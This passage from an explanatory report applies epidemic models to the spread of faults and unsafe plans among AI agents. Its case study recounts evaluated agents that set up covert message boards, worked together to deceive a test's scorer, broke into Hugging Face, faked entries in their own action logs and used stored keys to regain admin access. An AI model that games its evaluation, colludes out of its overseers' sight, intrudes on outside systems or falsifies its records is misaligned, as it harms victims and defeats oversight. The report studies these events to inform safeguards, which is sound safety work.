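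Human-written instructions also shape these networks. Hou and Ji caution that the patterns may reflect prompts and platform rules rather than social behaviour the agents developed themselves. For example, 63.4% of the posts in the study by Zerhoudi and colleagues were in a community called "general", which appeared in every posting example in the platform's instructions. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) adds that researchers cannot tell whether a given account is autonomous, directed by a person or simply operated by one.

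Silent reading is the most serious gap for a model of spread. An agent may read many posts each time it checks in and reply to none of them. The average comment in Holtz's data received 0.07 replies, so if replies were the only contacts, a claim made in a comment would hardly spread. R would be at most 0.07, even if everyone who replied adopted the claim. But an agent that read the comment without replying could repeat the claim in its own post, and the reply network would not show the connection.

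Human contact surveys have a similar problem. *Relevance of social contact definitions for use in infectious disease transmission modeling* notes that a model's validity can depend on how well the survey's definition of contact matches how the disease spreads. Mossong and colleagues acknowledge that their diaries miss people who share a confined space without speaking, though they think this probably carries less risk than conversation. For an AI agent, reading a message without replying may carry just as much risk as reading it and replying.

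### The star and the ring

Two networks can have the same average number of contacts but very different thresholds for spread. In a star, one central node exchanges messages with 100 outer nodes that have no contact with each other. In a ring of 101 nodes, each node exchanges messages with its two neighbours. Both networks average about two contacts per node.

If the star's centre starts with a value of 10 and each outer node with a value of 1, replacing each node's value with the sum of its neighbours' values gives the centre 100 and each outer node 10. Every value has grown tenfold, so the star's spectral radius is 10. In the ring, if every node starts at 1, the same step gives every node 2, so the spectral radius is 2.

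If each contact passes on a fault with probability 0.1, R is 1 in the star and 0.2 in the ring. R reaches 1 in the ring only when the probability rises to 0.5.

Now suppose the centre of the star can send but not receive, as when a supplier distributes an update. The spectral radius is zero, as explained earlier, but the centre still reaches every outer node in one step. The table shows the expected number of cases, including the first, when each node can become a case only once.

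| Network and first case | R at probability 0.1 | Expected cases | R at probability 0.5 | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way star, an outer node | 1.0 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 26 |
| Two-way star, the centre | 1.0 | 11 | 5.0 | 51 |
| One-way star, the centre | 0 | 11 | 0 | 51 |
| Ring, any node | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

When the fault starts at the centre, the two stars have the same number of cases, even though R is 5 in one and zero in the other. The return links raise R because R includes messages back to the centre, but these messages cause no new cases if the centre can't become a case again. The return links matter when the fault starts at an outer node, or when nodes can become cases repeatedly.

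A modeller can catch a faulty central update by reporting the largest column total of K alongside R. This total is the most new cases that any one node is expected to cause directly. At a probability of 0.5, it is 50 for both stars and 1 for the ring.

Many real deployments fall between the two stars. If 100 sessions read a shared file and m of them can also write to it, the spectral radius is √m. If each read or write transmits a fault with probability 0.5, R reaches 1 when only four sessions can write. Restricting who can write may therefore keep a fault from circulating, but it does not protect the readers if the file is wrong.

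Protecting the central node reduces the star's spectral radius to zero. Protecting one node in the ring leaves a line of 100 nodes with a spectral radius of 1.999. This is why protecting hubs helped much more in some of the networks that Balthrop and colleagues studied than in others.

In larger networks, it matters whether the nodes that receive the most also send the most. If nodes connect at random, the spectral radius is approximately

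average of (sources × recipients) / average number of contacts

where sources and recipients are the numbers of nodes that a given node receives from and sends to. Suppose the average is ten of each.

| Arrangement | Approximate spectral radius |
|---|---|
| Every node has 10 sources and 10 recipients | 10 |
| Half have 19 sources and 1 recipient; half have 1 source and 19 recipients | 1.9 |
| Half have 19 sources and 19 recipients; half have 1 of each | 18.1 |

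Human contacts resemble the last arrangement, because the people with the most chances to catch a disease also have the most chances to pass it on. POLYMOD participants averaged 13.4 contacts, with a standard deviation of about 10.6. Under random mixing, this variation would raise the spectral radius to about 22, about 60% above the average.

Moltbook looks more like the second arrangement. Price and colleagues ranked accounts by how actively they commented on others and by how much attention their own posts attracted, and no account appeared in both top-20 lists. In a reply network, this separation lowers R. Holtz's two-way pairs alone imply a spectral radius of at least about 2.3. If all contacts ran both ways and the average number per agent stayed the same, it would be at least 11.7. Other loops and hubs probably raise the real value above 2.3, and silent reading could raise it further.

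### Copies, resets and central repairs

Some differences come from the nodes themselves and not from the links between them. Most can work in either direction.

| Feature of AI agents | How it can speed up spread | How it can slow spread |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model weights | The same claim may convince every copy | Every copy may reject the same claim |
| Copying a session | Copies of a case are also cases | An operator can restore a clean copy |
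| Resetting a session | A reset erases corrections | A reset ends a case |
| Stored memory | A fault can return after a reset | A correction can survive a reset |
| Central updates | One fault can reach every user | One repair can reach every user |

Agents that share a model tend to be susceptible to the same false claims, so some claims may spread without any agent rejecting them while the rest die out at once, as in the earlier example of voting agents.

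Copying can create cases without any contact between agents. An operator might add capacity by copying sessions that are already running, including affected ones. If each case causes an average of 0.8 new cases through messages and 0.3 through copying, R is 1.1, above the threshold of 1. Starting the additional sessions from a clean copy would keep R at 0.8.

Resetting sessions is less effective because it also removes corrections. If agents in the model of Niu and colleagues check facts, lose corrections and withdraw false claims at the same rate, half of them lack a correction. If the operator also resets sessions at that rate, a case lasts half as long, but the share of agents without a correction rises to two thirds. With the adoption probability unchanged, R falls by a third instead of a half.

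Stored memory can undo the benefit of a reset. Suppose a session causes 0.4 new cases on average before its reset, and the next session has probability m of reading the fault in its stored notes and becoming a case. Counting that session as a new case gives R = 0.4 + m, which reaches 1 when m is 0.6. Clearing the notes would bring R back to 0.4, but could also delete useful corrections.

It is unclear how much this matters on Moltbook, because Zerhoudi and colleagues describe the agents as having no persistent memory across sessions, whereas Di Ciocco and colleagues treat the agents' memory systems as generally unknown. The values of R here are illustrative, not measured.

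Central repair has more direct evidence. Agents running Moltbook's standard software are instructed to fetch an instruction file from the platform and follow it, and since early February the interval has been 30 minutes. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared behaviour before and after six changes to the platform's instructions. Daily posts fell by 48% after a redesign around 1 March included an instruction not to post "just because it's been a while". This fits the idea that one file can change many agents at once, but the comparison had only four days of data after the change and no group of agents that kept the old instructions.

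Another result shows how misleading such comparisons can be. On 14 February, the platform told agents not to post cryptocurrency promotion in the "general" community, and the daily number of cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83%. But total posting in the community fell by about 80%, so the share of posts about cryptocurrency fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. The number of cryptocurrency posts was therefore only about 12% lower than it would have been at the earlier share.

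Whether a central repair arrives in time depends on how quickly the fault spreads. At R = 1.2, cases double about every 3.8 generations. If a repair takes 30 minutes to arrive, cases could grow about 240-fold by then with one-minute generations, but only by 44% with 15-minute generations. R is the same in both examples, so an operator can use it to tell whether an outbreak can grow, but not how long they have to respond.

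Balthrop and colleagues propose slowing an outbreak by throttling, which limits how many new connections a machine can make in a given period. The Nimda worm tried to infect about 400 new machines a second, while ordinary users rarely contacted more than one new web server a second. A limit of one a second would slow Nimda by a factor of 400, so spread that took a day would take more than a year, with little effect on normal use. If operators also removed cases at a steady rate, throttling would lower R as well, since each case would make fewer contacts before its removal. If an agent has a fixed number of messages to send, as in the earlier example, throttling might only delay the messages.

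Moltbook introduced a limit of this kind on 8 February, allowing new agents 3 posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours. Average first-day activity fell from 32.9 actions to 4.0, but the limit may explain only part of the decline. New agents still averaged 3.6 posts on their first day, which suggests that the limit did not restrain all of them, and comments fell sharply across the whole platform that week.

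Throttling also works only when harmful traffic looks different from normal traffic. Among Moltbook's 100 most active lasting agents, 26% of the gaps between actions were under one second, so a strict limit would interfere with much of their ordinary activity. An error such as the wrong notice period is even harder to throttle because it travels in the same messages and at the same speed as correct work.

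## How well do the models match what has happened?

The best test so far comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike the GPT-4o update or the Drift breach, this incident involved contact between agents, and outsiders could read the agents' own records. The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI also published a technical report on the incident.

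### How separate agents came to share a board

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a known software flaw. Each agent was meant to work alone. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw the agents had to use could not produce the required result. The agents could install software from a shared package store, which did not keep its users apart. Agents looking for a way to cheat noticed one another's activity there and found that they could write messages in the names of folders they created.

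The main board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task posted a request for ideas. Other agents had independently started a different board about five hours earlier. On the main board, 53 agents had posted within three hours of the first message, and 76 within six. Many more joined when OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

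About two in five text messages named a particular sender or recipient, but other agents could read them too. One agent with a large budget became a hub. METR estimates that this agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it.

Most of the collective work went into deceiving the program that scored the test. The agents turned to Hugging Face partly because they hoped to find information about that program. On 11 July one agent posted a way to read files on the company's servers. A second agent reproduced the method and posted its version. A third saw this, dropped another project, posted an alert and set up a place on the board to organise the attack. Over the following hours, the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. Roughly 700 agents took part in all.

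At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and all eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the main coordinators were gone by early that morning. METR doesn't know why, but thinks an outside process probably ended the runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack only on 20 July, when it disabled the board and stopped the test. Since self-correction did not stop the agents, a recovery rate estimated from these records would measure when runs ended and would provide little evidence of how readily agents abandon an unsafe plan. METR describes one agent that refused to join. Its search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did.

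Hugging Face investigated the attack as its victim. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, described an agent that was mapping out what it could do and behaving somewhat cautiously (Fortune, 2026). A victim's records can help date an attack, but they don't show which agents had read which messages beforehand.

### Was the reproduction number 1.5?

If 700 of 1,200 agents took part, the affected share z is 58%. Kermack and McKendrick's final-size equation is z = 1 − e^(−Rz), and solving it for R gives

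R = −ln(1 − z)/z = 0.875/0.583 = 1.5

The equation gives an R of 1.5 for the attack, well above the threshold of 1, but it gives an R above 1 for any share of agents taking part between zero and one. If only 1% of the agents had taken part, it would give 1.005. The equation assumes that the outbreak grew by transmission, so its result cannot be evidence that it did.

Suppose instead that each agent had an independent 58% chance of joining, because they all had similar training, tasks and instructions. The expected number of attackers would again be 700, but R would be zero.

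The result also depends on which agents the modeller counts.

| Population | Share that joined | R from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| 533 agents on the board at least four hours before the attack | Over 90% | About 2.6 or more |
| All 1,200 board users | 58% | 1.5 |
| 20,000 launched agents (an illustrative total) | 3.5% | 1.02 |

The 58% figure combines two very different groups. At least 480 of the 533 established users joined, so at most about 220 of the other 667 did. Some of those 667 had probably stopped running before the attack began, so they could not have joined. The equation assumes a fixed population that mixes evenly until the outbreak ends by itself, but OpenAI kept adding agents, and a mass shutdown cut the attack short.

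The count of 700 is uncertain too. It comes from an AI classifier that also counted preparatory steps, such as searching for exposed Hugging Face passwords and keys. Some agents may have taken part only briefly.

### Contagion or common cause?

There is good evidence that shared causes brought agents to the board. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents were also generally more likely to use the board when they had more room to reason.

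Training probably contributed as well. Agents had been leaving one another messages in the package store since May, and the research model behind most of the attack trained during that period. OpenAI found that training had rewarded improvised communication. OpenAI erased the old messages when it replaced the store on 6 July, but agents had built new message boards by 8 July. Some agents could also turn to Hugging Face without prompting. In May, one looking for a missing file searched the site and tried an exposed access key.

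Other evidence points to transmission. Agents used keys and methods that others had posted. One running GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, read protected data with a key taken from the board. On 19 July, agents running a different model found code and key material that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access. This resembles the spread through stored memory described earlier, which can happen after the source has stopped running. In reasoning quoted by METR, one agent cited both kinds of cause: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

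The most plausible explanation is that common causes made many agents willing to cheat, while messages gave them a shared target and the means to attack it. We would need more detailed evidence to estimate how many of the 700 cases were due to common causes and how many to messages.

**Message times.** Two totals, 53 agents after three hours and 76 after six, cannot establish that the board's growth was contagious, although it looks that way. Both totals fit a model in which each of 94 agents has the same chance per hour of finding the board, however many others have already posted. They also fit a contagion model with a pool of 76 agents, in which each poster attracts others. The models differ between those times, with about 32 posters after 90 minutes in the first and 11 in the second.

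Times for individual agents would be more useful, because an agent that joined the attack before reading about it on the board can't have got the idea there. METR charts when each agent first encountered the board, first wrote to it and first joined the attack, but doesn't publish the underlying times, which it had to reconstruct. The median error in its main check was about 12 seconds, but the error could reach hours where a transcript held few clues to the time.

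METR matched important messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and scored each reading from 1 to 5 by how much the reader then changed its behaviour. Such records are rare, and they come close to the data on contacts and adoptions that a spread model needs. However, METR published only totals and a few traced examples, so outsiders can't work out what each attacker had read before it joined. The matching also relied on AI analysis that METR says is often unreliable.

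The published reports contain no suitable comparison group. METR's main set of transcripts covers only agents whose records mention the board, so it leaves out similar agents that never found it. After the incident, OpenAI ran a comparison using the standing instructions and surrounding software from its products. In preliminary tests, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Shared instructions therefore matter a great deal, but this experiment did not vary access to the board.

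A better experiment would use the same model, tasks and budgets in a sealed simulation, and give only some agents a message board. Because the board supplied tools as well as encouragement, another group would receive the methods posted there without the messages about what other agents were doing. If that group attacked as often as the agents with the full board, seeing others join would have made little difference.

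Repeating the whole experiment would also help to show whether the attack spread between agents or each agent decided independently. If R were 1.5, with the Poisson assumption used earlier, an attack starting from one agent would die out early in about 42% of repeats and reach about 58% of agents in most of the others. If 1,200 agents each decided independently, with about a 58% chance of attacking, 95% of repeats would have between about 666 and 734 attackers. Wide variation between repeats would therefore be evidence against independent decisions, if the experimenters kept the shared conditions the same.

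### The public wiki

A second case offers much less evidence. Wu and colleagues cite a reconstruction of the revision history of DSEWiki, a public wiki. It identified about 18,000 posts by agents that called themselves OpenAI systems. The posts included answers to tasks and ways around restrictions. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents used a public wiki as a shared message board.

The independent reconstruction covers the posts, their content and the identities their writers claimed. It does not show how many agents were involved, since a few busy ones could have written thousands of posts each. A revision history omits agents that read without posting, so nobody can calculate what share of exposed agents adopted anything. It also does not show whether the agents told one another about the wiki.

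The layered models assume, among other things, that agents can communicate through a service that nobody included in the deployment's design. The wiki supports this assumption but gives no usable estimate of R.

### What a useful validation requires

A modeller who derives R = 1.5 from the 58% and then uses it to "predict" that 58% of agents will join has not tested the model. A test requires fixing the parameters before the outcome is known. The two growth curves above fail this test. They fit the first six hours but level off below 100 agents, whereas the board eventually had about 1,200 because OpenAI launched more agents. A model would also need the launch schedule to make a fair prediction.

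The model should then predict outbreaks that were not used to fit it. Other practices also spread on the same board, and these could be used as a test. Agents developed ways to fake entries in the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain successful examples. If R were 1.5 for every practice on the board, far more agents should have adopted this one, so the adoption probability evidently depends on what is spreading. At least three agents had faked entries before the method that became popular appeared, but METR found no sign that they had shared easy-to-use code. This fits the tentative finding from the handoff test that agents are more likely to continue an unsafe plan when the next action is ready to run.

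A model of spread should also predict who joins better than a simple model of common exposure does. Giving every agent a 58% chance of joining would be too weak a comparison, because susceptibility clearly varied. About 95% of the attackers used OpenAI's research model and 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol. Given the number of transcripts from each, this implies that roughly 62% of board users running the research model joined, compared with 29% of those running GPT-5.6 Sol. A fair comparison would predict who joins from each agent's AI model, task, reasoning budget and launch time. If adding contacts does not improve those predictions for a new batch of agents, the network is not needed to make them.

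Finally, the modeller should test how much missing contacts affect the results. METR's first set of about 285 transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and its final set contained just over 90%. If the gaps were random, both ends of a contact would appear about 9% of the time in the first set and 81% in the final set. OpenAI had assembled the first set by searching for signs of the intrusion, so its gaps were not random. Attackers would be overrepresented in it, and the final-size equation would give too high an R. Deleting some recorded contacts, first at random and then in biased ways, and estimating R again each time would show how fragile the estimate is.

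None of the AI studies discussed so far reports a test that meets all these requirements. Their evidence falls into the following classes.

| Model | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues, false claims among agents | Assumed inputs; small laboratory measurement |
| Wu and colleagues, unsafe plans | Laboratory measurement of adoption; assumed contacts |
| *From Spark to Fire*, errors among agents | Fitted traces from laboratory runs |
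| Liu, influence between models | Fitted traces from laboratory runs |
| Wang, contaminated data and models | Mostly assumed inputs; limited field data; laboratory measurement on GPT-2 |
| Leytes, suppliers and banks | Assumed inputs |
| *Cascade Amplification*, medical administration | Assumed inputs |
| Bass and Hawkes models, applied to misuse | Assumed inputs; field totals without contacts |
| IBM's models of computer viruses | Field data on real incidents |

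The IBM models were built for an older technology, but they are a useful precedent because the incident records they drew on also showed which known viruses had failed to spread. Reports about AI agents mostly describe outbreaks large enough to attract attention, and a model fitted only to those would overestimate how often small outbreaks grow.

### Can an uncalibrated model still rank safeguards?

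Operators have to choose safeguards now, and a model that gets R wrong may still rank them correctly. A filter that halves the adoption probability lowers R more than one that cuts it by a third, whatever the number of contacts, as long as each filter works equally well on every route. The operator can therefore compare the two by measuring the filters, without having to measure the network.

Many real choices are between safeguards that act on different parts of the system. Suppose an operator can either close a shared board or train agents so that their adoption probability halves. Which is better depends on how much of the spread goes through the board. If the board accounts for 95% of R, closing it leaves 5% of R, while the training leaves 50%. If the board accounts for only 30%, closing it leaves 70%, so the training is better.

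METR reports OpenAI's estimate that, in the Hugging Face incident, the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through the package store. METR thinks other channels were minor. If a channel's share of communication is a fair guide to its share of the spread, closing the board looks far more effective than halving adoption.

But agents can make new contacts. If a share s of the board's traffic moves to another channel and spreads the plan just as well there, closing the board leaves

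0.05 + 0.95s

of the original R. This exceeds 50% once s is above about 47%. Agents had a new board within about three days of losing the old one, even though OpenAI had also tightened access to the store, so a figure above 47% is plausible. OpenAI later removed the store from that research environment altogether, which should make replacement harder, but the wiki suggests that agents with internet access could go elsewhere.

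A simulation with fixed links would miss this reversal because it assumes that s is zero. The objection is therefore right about choices between closing a channel and changing the agents, for which a single simulated network is a poor basis. An operator can rely more on a ranking that holds across a wide range of contact patterns, including some in which agents replace the links they lose. Where the ranking changes, as it does here at 47%, the operator can still learn from the model which quantity is worth measuring before committing to one safeguard.
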